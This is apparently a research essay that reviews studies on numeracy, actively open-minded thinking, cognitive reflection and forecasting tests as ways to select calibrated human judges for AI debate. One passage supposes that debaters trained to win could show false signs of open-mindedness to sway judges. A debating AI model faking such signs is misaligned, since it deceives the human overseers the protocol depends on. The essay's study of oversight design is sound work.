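There is some experimental evidence that numeracy makes people's risk judgments more consistent. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) randomly assigned people to six sessions of either quick approximate arithmetic or a spatial memory task. Of the 708 people assigned to training, 321 finished. Those who practised arithmetic then averaged about 3.9 out of 7 on a numeracy test, compared with 3.4 for the memory group, but they did no better on ordinary arithmetic problems. They gave inconsistent risk judgments in 33% of cases, against 42% in the memory group, which was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.07). A second measure of inconsistency gave p = 0.021, but the averages printed for it are in the opposite direction to the paper's conclusion. I would treat the effect as tentative.

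Consistency doesn't guarantee calibration, since a person's probabilities can fit together perfectly and all be too high. Even numerate people are not very consistent when they judge combinations of claims, which matter for debates. Winman and colleagues asked people about combined pairs of statements, for instance that France has more inhabitants than Peru and Sweden has more than Estonia. A combination can't be more likely than either of its parts, but on average people broke this rule about half the time, and the most numerate did so only slightly less often. Overconfidence was also greater for combinations than for single statements (0.096 against 0.035). Numeracy made about the same difference to both, so even the more numerate people were probably too sure of the combinations. This suggests that a debate protocol should ask judges about one subclaim at a time and multiply the probabilities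 for them.

Finally, numerate people may think for longer and check their answers. Ghazal and colleagues timed the newspaper readers on a page of three financial choices. More numerate readers spent slightly longer (a correlation of 0.07), and readers who spent longer made slightly better choices (also 0.07). Numeracy correlated with better choices at 0.26. They concluded that deliberation partly explains the benefit of numeracy, but on these figures it explains a few per cent at most, and in the second sample the effect was not statistically significant. They thought the effect was larger than their crude timing could show. They also pointed out that thinking for longer often fails to improve calibration, because people use the time to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

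Ghazal and colleagues also reported that numerate people were better calibrated, but they used "calibrated" in an unusual sense. After the heart-drug question, people rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared this rating with the accuracy of their answer.

| Level on the Berlin test | Newspaper readers: confidence matched accuracy | Newspaper readers: overconfident | Survey sample: confidence matched accuracy | Survey sample: overconfident |
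|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 48% | 27% | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 56% | 21% | 45% | 26% |
| 3 | 61% | 15% | 56% | 16% |
| 4 (highest) | 65% | 8% | 62% | 16% |

The trend is clear, but it may show only that numerate people were better at the problem. The more numerate newspaper readers were slightly more confident than the rest. Each reader answered only one question, so it is impossible to check whether anyone's confidence matched how often they were right. The Swedish study is much better evidence because it had 100 questions per person and accounted for differences in knowledge.

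### Politically charged statistics

A numerate person may not use their skill even-handedly. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223/298) and 84% of those without it (107/128), so the figures favour gun control. Someone who compared only 223 with 107 might conclude that gun control increases crime. A numerate supporter of gun control would dislike that conclusion and have a reason to keep calculating, while an equally numerate opponent might be happy to stop there.

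*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reported this kind of selective reasoning. Participants saw the same difficult data, presented as a study of either a skin rash treatment or a gun control ban. More numerate people did much better on the skin rash version. On the gun control version, answers divided along political lines, and the most numerate people were the most divided. If this is generally true, screening for numeracy would select judges who are especially good at defending what they already believe.

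Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The mixed results included *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). The failures included *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), in which 1,114 Democrats and Republicans showed no sign of politically motivated reasoning.

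Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "motivated numeracy effect"*, also found that people's politics biased their answers but did not find that numeracy made the bias worse. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that it was misleading to call this a failure to replicate, because their sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and political views.

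Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped about as much when the answer went against their politics (a coefficient of 0.110) as when it suited them (0.111). On gun control alone, the less numerate half appeared to be more biased than the more numerate half, the opposite of the original finding, but the difference was not statistically significant.

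This test is larger and more careful than most of the earlier ones, and it makes me doubt that numeracy generally worsens political bias. Across the five topics, numerate people were right more often, but they were about as politically biased as everyone else.

These experiments measured only accuracy, because each person said whether a policy had increased or decreased something without giving a probability. A numerate person could have been right more often and still been far too sure of the answers that suited them. The participants in Uppsala probably had little stake in questions such as whether France was larger than Costa Rica, so we don't know whether numerate people would be as well calibrated on claims they badly wanted to be true.

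## Actively open-minded thinking and related thinking styles

Numerate people seem to be about as politically biased as everyone else, so a good judge probably needs to be willing to be proved wrong as well as good with numbers. The psychologist Jonathan Baron called this actively open-minded thinking (AOT). People who score highly on AOT questionnaires tend to be less overconfident. This may be partly because they gather more information before they answer, which a debate judge with only a transcript can't do.

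### Baron's definition and similar traits

Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025), in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, divide Baron's idea into three parts. A good thinker searches for possibilities and evidence for as long as the importance of the question warrants, is fair to alternatives to the answer they first favoured, and ends up as confident as the amount and quality of their thinking justify. Baron and High (2019), in *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, say that people should stop thinking when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

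The third part sounds like calibration but is slightly different, because it concerns the thinking behind a probability rather than the outcomes. Someone who examines a question thoroughly and fairly before saying 90% may have met Baron's standard, even if only 70% of the claims they rate at 90% are true.

Researchers usually measure AOT by asking people how much they agree with statements about good thinking. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* lists the 11 items of a recent version. One is "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." Another is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", for which disagreement earns the higher score. The items cover beliefs about how people ought to think. According to the same page, the scale does not measure thinking itself.

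AOT overlaps with several other traits, including need for cognition and openness to experience, but is far from identical to them. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. A person could love difficult puzzles and still refuse to reconsider a favourite theory. Newton (2021) found that questionnaire items about enjoying effortful thinking formed a separate group from the AOT items. Openness to experience is a broader personality trait that includes curiosity about ideas and tolerance of unfamiliar values. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, found that AOT correlated at 0.36 with need for cognition and 0.23 with openness.

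### Foxes and hedgehogs

Philip Tetlock's contrast between foxes and hedgehogs is closer to AOT, and his results bear directly on calibration. He borrowed the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and piece together sometimes conflicting information. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that foxes are more willing to change their minds and more likely to remember their mistakes.

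In *Expert political judgment* (2006), Tetlock reported that among experts who forecast political events, foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. Greater caution alone can't explain this, because it might have improved the foxes' calibration but wouldn't have made their probabilities any better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

According to Collins, this was the only dimension that distinguished more accurate experts from less accurate ones, and subject expertise increased confidence more than accuracy. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalled how political advisers on both left and right had explained away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s, a habit that keeps even knowledgeable people from learning much from their mistakes.

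Foxes did better only relative to other experts. Collins notes that simple formulas predicting that the recent past would continue beat the experts. Tetlock also identified foxes by questionnaire, and one of his questions, reproduced in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Quiz*, describes Berlin's two types of thinker. The experts brought their own knowledge to the forecasts, so it is hard to say whether foxes had collected better evidence or used their evidence better.

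### Three studies of gathering information

Haran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in three online studies of Americans. Besides AOT, they measured need for cognition, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and maximizing (looking for the best option instead of settling for a good enough one).

In the first study, 183 people looked at pictures of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time, as many times as they liked. They then named the most common type of object, said how sure they were, and gave a range they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. People with higher AOT scores looked more often (a correlation of about 0.25, judging by the reported regressions) and were more accurate at identifying the most common type (about 0.18).

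The ranges provide the best evidence on calibration. They should have contained the total 80% of the time but did so only 52%. Higher AOT scores went with better ranges (about 0.28). For each extra point on the seven-point AOT scale, a person's ranges contained the total about 11 percentage points more often. People who looked more often did not give wider ranges, so they seem to have improved by getting closer to the right number rather than by admitting more doubt.

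The confidence ratings had less room for improvement, since people were on average 69% confident about the most common type and right 72% of the time. Those who looked more often had a slightly smaller gap between confidence and accuracy (a correlation of −0.17), but Haran and colleagues did not report how this gap related to AOT itself.

With the number of looks held constant, actively open-minded thinking no longer predicted whether people identified the most common type, and it predicted the quality of their ranges less strongly. Need for cognition, grit and maximizing did not predict performance at all.

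In the second study, Haran and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people to see each picture two, five or eight times, rather than letting them choose how much information to get.

| Number of looks | Right about the most common type | Mean confidence | 80% ranges that contained the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0% | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 63.7% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 70.1% | 36.8% |

This time, neither AOT nor any of the other traits predicted the choices or the ranges. Haran and colleagues concluded that open-minded people had done better in the first study because they gathered more information, not because they used it better.

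This explanation fits the choices better than the ranges, because extra looks improved choices, at least up to five looks, but did not improve ranges. So the number of looks alone can't easily explain why people who chose to look more often gave better ranges in the first study. Perhaps they were more careful in general, or kept looking until they had a good estimate. The second study could also have missed a small effect. With 220 people, a correlation smaller than about 0.13 would not be statistically significant, and AOT had correlated with correct choices at only 0.18 even when people could look as often as they liked.

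The third study was more realistic. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from a past season, and before each prediction they could request up to ten facts about the teams. People with higher AOT scores requested more facts, although the average was only about two per game. Overall, participants were 71% confident and right 57% of the time.

Haran and colleagues split the games by whether the team with the better record won. In the six games it won, people with higher AOT scores made more accurate predictions. They were also less overconfident, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the seven-point scale. Their confidence was not reliably lower, so most of this difference came from being right more often. In the four games it lost, people with higher AOT scores made slightly worse predictions, though this was not quite statistically significant (p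 = 0.07), and AOT did not predict overconfidence.

Splitting the games makes AOT look more useful than it was, since nobody could have known in advance which games would be upsets. Good calibration requires a person's probabilities to be right across all ten games. Haran and colleagues gave no overall figure for AOT, but the worse predictions on the upsets must have offset some of the gain on the other games.

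The upsets also show that gathering more information can backfire. People who requested more facts did worse on these games (a correlation of −0.50), because the facts favoured the team that lost. The football facts were misleading by chance, but in a debate one side may choose its facts to mislead the judge.

### Weighing arguments in a fixed transcript

A judge with a fixed transcript is in much the same position as people in the second study. If AOT helps only by making people search longer, it should do little for such a judge. It might help more if the judge could question the debaters or ask for more evidence.

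But the second study is a weak test of whether open-minded people weigh evidence more fairly, because nobody began with an opinion that could bias their judgement of which type of object was most common. Haran and colleagues acknowledged this.

Other research suggests that AOT does more than prolong the search for facts. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) reviewed 25 years of work on AOT, much of it their own. In an early study, people with higher AOT scores evaluated arguments better, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Scores on a later 30-item scale correlated with scores on all 20 parts of a rational thinking test battery, which includes probabilistic reasoning and avoiding overconfidence. For 17 of the 20 parts, the AOT scale improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone.

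Reasoning problems like these usually contain all the information people need, but many also have a tempting wrong answer. Stanovich and Toplak think that open-minded people are more willing to set that answer aside and imagine alternatives. *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2023) reports that actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy on reasoning tasks better than cognitive reflection did, and also better predicted how well people told their right answers from their wrong ones. Telling right answers from wrong ones is discrimination, not calibration, but it would be useful in someone judging a debate. Even with a fixed transcript, a judge can look for an objection that nobody answered or think of one that neither debater raised.

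The evidence for AOT is much less encouraging when people care about the conclusion. In their review, Stanovich and Toplak found that AOT scores mostly don't predict myside bias, even though avoiding it is central to Baron's idea. Myside bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or wants to be true. In one study, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with high AOT scores did so just as much as the rest. In another, AOT scores predicted neither bias in the arguments people produced nor bias in how they evaluated evidence. The review also cites a study by Eichmeier and Stenhouse in which people rated the strength of political arguments. AOT scores were unrelated to how much they favoured their own side.

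Measurement may be part of the problem. Researchers often calculate myside bias by subtracting one rating from another, and such difference scores can be unreliable, which would hide a weak relationship. But several research groups have failed to find the relationship using different methods. Kahan and Corbin even found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, although a later study did not replicate this.

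Stanovich and Toplak distinguish myside bias from belief bias, which AOT does predict. Belief bias occurs when what people know about the world interferes with their logic. For example, all living things need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are living things. People tend to accept this argument because its conclusion is true, but they have no emotional stake in it, so an open-minded person can set that knowledge aside. Setting aside a political or moral conviction is much harder. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that people may not notice that the evidence conflicts with their conviction, or may notice and keep the conviction anyway.

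Baron's similar explanation is that people can sincerely endorse open-minded thinking and practise it on most subjects but make exceptions where they are strongly committed. Stanovich and Toplak go further and argue that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person, since people who show a lot of it on one issue don't tend to show a lot on another.

If this is right, AOT may help a judge assess factual subclaims, such as whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but not contested questions, such as whether Americans spend too much on it. Breaking a contested question into factual subclaims could therefore make it easier to judge, though less so if the judge could see which political conclusion each subclaim supported.

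AOT may also affect which debater a judge trusts. Baron and High found that people who endorse open-minded thinking are more sensitive to signs of it in others. Such a judge might reasonably trust a debater who admits uncertainty and considers the other side. But debaters who learn to win could learn to show these signs even when they are wrong.

### Problems with the questionnaires

An AOT questionnaire would be a risky way to choose judges because it is easy to fake. Applicants could guess that they were supposed to agree that people should consider evidence against their own conclusions. Erceg and colleagues warn that people may give such answers to make a good impression. Average scores in their four studies were about 4 out of 5, even though the participants weren't competing for anything. Scores that high leave less room to tell people apart, and applicants would probably score even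 higher.

The reliability of the scales also varies. Researchers often report internal consistency (alpha), which is high when people who score well on one item also tend to score well on the others. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used an eight-item AOT scale in a forecasting tournament. Its alpha was 0.64 among volunteer forecasters but only 0.24 among paid online workers. If the scale was that unreliable among the workers, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.20 at most, so a weak result for AOT in that group would be little evidence that the trait doesn't matter.

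Alpha can underestimate reliability when a scale measures several things, and AOT scales often do. *Actively open-minded thinking* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, 2018) found that the widely used 41-item version had four dimensions. Stanovich and Toplak accept much of this criticism and note that three of the four dimensions consisted mainly of items they have since dropped.

Paid participants can produce reliable data. The 11-item scale that Erceg and colleagues used had an internal consistency of 0.88 (by omega, a measure similar to alpha) among 173 Americans recruited through a survey platform. In a Croatian sample, scores a month apart correlated at 0.78. The 0.24 figure may partly reflect careless answers, because someone who agrees with every statement will endorse both open-minded and closed-minded ones.

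The wording of the items can also put some groups at a disadvantage. Several short scales had produced correlations of about −0.6 or −0.7 between AOT and religiosity, much stronger than Stanovich and Toplak had found with their longer scales. They traced the difference to items about revising one's "beliefs". A religious person may take this to mean their faith, while a secular person may think of something that matters much less to them. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between AOT and religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they may have missed the problem for years because everyone who wrote the items was secular. (Four of the seven items that Haran and colleagues used mention beliefs.)

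Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item scale that avoids the word and has an estimated alpha of 0.84. But better wording doesn't remove every difference between groups. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* gives a correlation of around 0.35 between AOT and political liberalism. Choosing only high scorers would therefore tend to produce a more liberal and less religious group of judges. That would be a serious drawback for debates about politics, especially as high scorers don't seem any less biased towards their own side.

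### Measuring what people do

Erceg and colleagues developed an alternative in which people say what they would do in everyday situations. In one, a wine enthusiast believes that a daily glass is healthy, but a friend mentions new research that found even small amounts harmful. The possible answers are to dismiss the research (one point), listen but keep believing that wine is healthy (two points), or become less certain and admit that the friend may well be right (three points).

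In a study of 379 Croatians, scores on this test correlated at 0.42 with the ordinary AOT questionnaire. The researchers also asked people whether eight news headlines were true and how confident they were. Overconfidence scores correlated at −0.29 with the new test and −0.41 with the questionnaire. Adding the new test to the questionnaire did not improve the prediction of overconfidence by a statistically significant amount.

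These correlations mostly reflect accuracy. People with higher questionnaire scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones (a correlation of 0.39), and the published figures imply that their confidence was only slightly lower (roughly −0.1). People also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 rather than giving probabilities. The researchers divided these ratings by 7, so someone who was "not at all confident" counted as 14% sure instead of 50%.

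The new test was also less reliable than the questionnaire. Scores taken a month apart correlated at 0.64, and at only 0.34 for the part about overconfidence. In the American sample, the test's correlation with the questionnaire fell to 0.27. The test may be harder to fake because the best answer often has a drawback, such as going against a doctor's advice, but it still measures only what people say they would do. The scoring could also reward gullibility. One report from a friend may not be a good reason to change your mind much about wine, and a judge who is swayed by every new argument would be easy to manipulate.

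A more direct test would observe how people handle evidence. Haran and colleagues suggested using their search tasks to assess training, and these tasks at least measure behavior, since they count the looks or facts a person requests. But for a judge with a fixed transcript, weighing evidence fairly matters more than searching for it. Stanovich and Toplak argue that the way to measure this is to show someone evidence against a particular belief they hold and see how they respond. Candidates could, for example, give probabilities for factual claims they would like to be true, before and after reading arguments on each side. If the testers knew whether enough of the claims were true, this would measure calibration directly.

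## Fluid intelligence, cognitive reflection and tests of probabilistic reasoning

Ability tests are attractive for choosing judges because applicants can't fake a correct solution, whereas they can make themselves sound open-minded on a questionnaire. People who do well on tests of fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection tend to make more accurate forecasts. It is much less clear that they are better calibrated, because almost all of the studies measured only accuracy.

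### Two abilities with overlapping scores

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems that need little prior knowledge. A typical test item is a number series such as 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The test-taker has to notice that the gaps grow by one each time, so the next number is 17. In Raven's matrices, another common test, the test-taker picks the piece that completes a grid of abstract patterns.

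The standard test of cognitive reflection has three questions, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The arithmetic is easy for anyone who doubts their first answer. Yagudin and colleagues report that about half of new participants have already seen the test, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it for screening.

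Scores on these tests correlate with numeracy scores partly because the tests require some of the same skills. The bat-and-ball problem and number series involve arithmetic, and numeracy questions often have a tempting wrong answer, such as the one people get by using the wrong denominator in the Berlin Numeracy Test's choir question. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Yagudin and colleagues report correlations of 0.31 to 0.61 between cognitive reflection and IQ measures.

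In a pilot study of 170 people by Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, cognitive reflection correlated at 0.55 with Raven's matrices, 0.56 with number series and 0.38 with the Berlin test. The Berlin test correlated more weakly with the matrices (0.12) and number series (0.24), although a test with four questions is bound to be noisy.

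How much each ability predicts beyond the others depends on the task. Yagudin and colleagues cite a study by Toplak and others in which cognitive reflection explained a further 11.2% of the variation in performance on reasoning-bias problems, after the researchers controlled for IQ, other mental abilities and thinking style. Many of those problems, like those on a reflection test, have tempting wrong answers, so a reflection test should predict performance best on them. In the Swedish study of geographical statements, numeracy still predicted calibration when fluid intelligence was held constant. Of these abilities, fluid intelligence seems to matter most for forecasting accuracy.

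### Ability in a forecasting tournament

The main evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of its participants made about 199 events over two years. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. All 743 had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests before they began forecasting. The analysis left out the top 2% of forecasters, who had moved to elite teams after the first year, but including them did not change the results.

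The participants had an average Brier score of 0.30 on the 0 to 2 scale. Someone who always divided the probability equally among the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Participants could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question to avoid rewarding those who chose easy ones.

The table gives each test's correlation with accuracy. The last column corrects these correlations for unreliability, as described earlier, using the reliability of each test and of the accuracy scores (0.88).

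| Measure | Reliability | Correlation with accuracy | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive reflection, 3 questions | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Cognitive reflection, 4 further questions | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Numeracy, 3 questions | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Political knowledge, first year | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Political knowledge, second year | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
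| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Low need for closure (little urge to settle a question quickly) | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fox rather than hedgehog, one question | – | 0.09 | – |

The numeracy test was far too easy. At least 86% of people answered each of its three questions correctly, so it hardly distinguished between them. Numeracy looks unimportant in the uncorrected results, but correcting for the test's low reliability suggests that it might matter as much as matrix reasoning. That correction is little better than a guess, though, because the reliability was only 0.11.

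By a rough calculation from the published correlations, Raven's matrices alone explain about 5% of the variation in forecasting accuracy, and all four ability tests together explain about 6%. In the same calculation, a regression on all four tests gives the matrices a standardised coefficient of about 0.18 and the other three about 0.05 each. Once someone's matrices score is known, a short reflection test therefore adds little to a prediction of how accurate their forecasts will be.

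Intelligence and political knowledge each predicted accuracy when Mellers and colleagues included both in the same model, so intelligent people were not more accurate simply because they knew more about politics. Matrix scores were also almost unrelated to political knowledge (correlations of 0.05 and 0.08). Open-minded thinking had no statistically significant additional effect in that model, although it had a small effect in a later, more complicated one.

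Intelligence, knowledge and open-minded thinking together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they explained about 10% of the variation. The multiple correlation was 0.34 for people's working conditions (whether they had training in probability and worked in a team) and 0.54 for their behaviour in the tournament (how often they revised their forecasts and how long they spent on them). However, nobody can observe this behaviour before the work begins. All three kinds of information together had a multiple correlation of 0.64. Mellers and colleagues noted that all of these figures would be lower for new data, because they had fitted the models to the same forecasts they were trying to explain.

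The advantage of intelligence also seemed to shrink with practice. Matrix scores correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. However, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyzed four years of data from the same series of tournaments and found that cognitive ability and practice contributed largely independently to accuracy. If practice does reduce the advantage, an intelligence test would be more useful for choosing people to judge a few debates than for choosing permanent staff.

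Mellers and colleagues did not report calibration separately, but one of their results is relevant. They worked out how often each person's forecast was on the correct side of 50%. On average this was 75% of the days on which a forecast was active. This measure ignores confidence, since someone who says 51% gets the same credit as someone who says 99%, yet its correlation with the average Brier score was 0.89. Differences in accuracy therefore seem to have come mostly from backing the right outcome, and less from choosing the right level of confidence. (People who chose easy questions would have done well on both measures, which probably makes the correlation higher.)

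### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

A multiple correlation of 0.31 is too low to pick out good forecasters reliably. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with cognitive tasks, does far better, explaining 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery* software contains the tasks that the project tried. Besides matrices, number series and cognitive reflection, they include reading graphs, extending a time series and giving consistent probabilities to related statements. In a task on denominator neglect, people have five seconds to choose between two lotteries, one with 10 coins and the other with 400. If 2 of the 10 coins and 60 of the 400 are gold, the smaller lottery is the better choice, because it gives a 20% chance of gold rather than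 15%. Someone who neglects the denominators might choose the larger lottery because it has more gold coins.

Another task tests Bayesian reasoning. A computer draws balls from one of two boxes, putting each ball back before drawing the next, and people judge which box it is using. In a harder version, they give the probability that the next ball will be blue.

Suppose one box holds 70% blue balls and 30% red, and another holds 30% blue and 70% red. Five balls are drawn from one of the boxes, each equally likely to be the one used, and four are blue and one is red. Each blue ball multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly blue box by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each red ball divides them by the same amount. The final odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The chance that the next ball is blue is 0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3, or 67%.

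If the computer uses the mostly blue box only one time in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same five draws raise them to 12.7 to 9, a probability of 59%. Someone who ignored the base rate would still say 93%.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. This is encouraging for selecting judges, since weighing a new argument in a debate is somewhat like updating on a new draw. But someone can score low on the Bayesian task without being overconfident. In 1966, Phillips and Edwards used a similar task to study what they called conservatism, the tendency to revise probabilities too little. A conservative person in the first example might say 75% instead of 93%.

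### What the 75% means

The 75% refers to accuracy, and much of it probably comes from the forecasting questions. In the main study, 1,194 people answered surveys in seven waves. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues report in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* that the preregistered analysis used forecasts from waves 2, 4 and 6 to predict the accuracy of forecasts in waves 1 and 7. It therefore tested whether people who forecast well on some occasions also do so on others, not whether a formula developed on one group of people works on another.

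Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, analysed data from 1,147 people in the same project and found that accuracy in some surveys predicted accuracy in others much better when people used a quantile format than when they used a probability format. For a question about the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble on May 31, 2024, people using the quantile format named five values, including one they thought the rate had a 5% chance of not exceeding and one they thought it had a 95% chance of not exceeding. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges. Accuracy in three surveys explained 66% of the variance in the same people's accuracy in two others with the quantile format, but only 17% with the probability format.

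Zhu and colleagues used simulations to find out why. In the probability format, good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores when the outcome is close to what most people expected. When the outcome is a surprise, only a bad forecaster who put an extreme probability on it can get a perfect score. Part of the difference between good and bad quantile scores may also come from people misunderstanding the format, since some entered their five values in reverse order or in the shape of a bell curve.

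A debate judge would put probabilities on claims, which is closer to the format that worked badly, so a strong result from quantile forecasts may not carry over.

The 75% is also close to the limit set by measurement error. Quantile scores from the first and last surveys correlated at 0.58. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the two would have a reliability of about 0.73, so even a perfect measure of forecasting skill could explain only about 73% of its variance. The consistency of answers within each survey suggests a slightly higher limit of about 80%. Either the 75% has been corrected for measurement error, or the test captures almost everything about people's accuracy that any test could.

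Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so a cut-off there would reject a third of them. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters. Many of these test-takers may be talented people who had never entered a tournament, or an hour of testing may not separate excellent forecasters from good ones.

### Choosing the next task for each person

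Unlike forecasting questions, cognitive tasks can be scored without waiting for outcomes, and Merkle and colleagues found that they predict accuracy surprisingly well on their own. Scores on the full set of tasks correlated with quantile accuracy at about 0.7 in the pilot study and 0.67 among the 1,194 people in the main study. The main study's correlation stayed about the same when the researchers scored its participants with a formula estimated entirely from the pilot, which is good evidence that the cognitive tests, at least, predict accuracy in new people.

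These correlations are about three times as high as the 0.22 that Mellers and colleagues found for intelligence, partly because more tests were used and partly because the Good Judgment Project's participants were unusually able. They did better on the matrices than first-year students at the University of Toronto and about as well on cognitive reflection as students at MIT. Merkle and colleagues recruited their pilot participants on Facebook, and a more varied group makes it easier to find a relationship between ability and accuracy. The quantile format probably raised the correlations too. If the people being considered as judges were all graduates who had volunteered for difficult work, the lower correlation would be more realistic.

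The full set of tasks takes about 103 minutes, so Merkle and colleagues looked for a way to shorten it. They used an item-response model, which estimates a person's ability and the properties of each test at the same time. The model's basic equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

Here θ is the person's ability, with 0 as the average, β is how easy the test is, and α is how strongly scores on it depend on ability. Scores run from 0 to 1. On an easy test with β = 2 and α = 1, the expected score is 0.73 for a person of below-average ability (θ = −1), 0.88 for an average person and 0.95 for a person of above-average ability (θ = 1). The first two scores differ by 0.15 and the last two by only 0.07, so this test is better for distinguishing below-average people from average ones than average people from above-average ones.

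The model expresses this as the amount of information a test gives about a person at each level of ability. More information means a more precise estimate. An adaptive test uses these figures as follows:

1. Everyone starts with the task that is most informative about an average person.
2. The computer estimates the person's ability from their results so far.
3. It gives them the remaining task that is most informative at that level of ability, or most informative per minute.
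4. It repeats the second and third steps until the time runs out.

Merkle and colleagues tested the procedure on existing data from 146 people in the pilot, entering each person's scores in the order the procedure would have given the tasks. The first task, on denominator neglect, takes only two or three minutes, but scores on it alone correlated at more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation levelled off after about an hour, so the last half hour of testing was unnecessary.

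Most of the time saved came from choosing good tests rather than tailoring them to the person, since the procedure gave people the tasks in much the same order. A fixed selection would probably work about as well. In the pilot, six scores that took 17 minutes to collect correlated 0.61 with accuracy. Adding the matrices and another abstract reasoning test raised the correlation to 0.67 but increased the total time to 38 minutes.

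The tests are better at finding weak forecasters than outstanding ones. Nearly all of them gave more information about people of below-average ability. The model also treated the best score in the pilot as the maximum for each test, which makes it harder to distinguish exceptional people. If debate needs only reasonably competent judges, a short set of tests could exclude many unsuitable applicants. It would be much less useful for finding the superjudges that Irving and Askell hoped for. Harder tasks might help, since Setti and colleagues found that harder forecasting questions measured skilled forecasters better.

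### Ability and calibration

All of these tests may predict accuracy rather than calibration. Scores on quantile forecasts don't fully rule this out, because they depend on both. People lose points if their ranges are badly placed or too narrow, but someone who knows roughly where an exchange rate will be can score well even if they are somewhat overconfident.

Setti and colleagues propose an alternative scoring method that could hide a bias shared by most participants. A person gets the highest ability estimate when their five values match those the model predicts for the question. The model uses the participants' own answers to estimate how far apart those values should be. If most participants gave ranges that were too narrow, someone who gave suitably wide ones would get a lower ability estimate.

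Merkle and colleagues did measure calibration directly, with a general-knowledge quiz, and their pilot data allow a rough test of the objection. The next table shows how this measure correlated with other tests. The last column gives partial correlations, calculated from the published correlations, that hold constant the share of quiz questions people got right.

| Test | Correlation with calibration | With quiz knowledge held constant |
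|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Number series | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Denominator neglect, first version | 0.24 | 0.07 |
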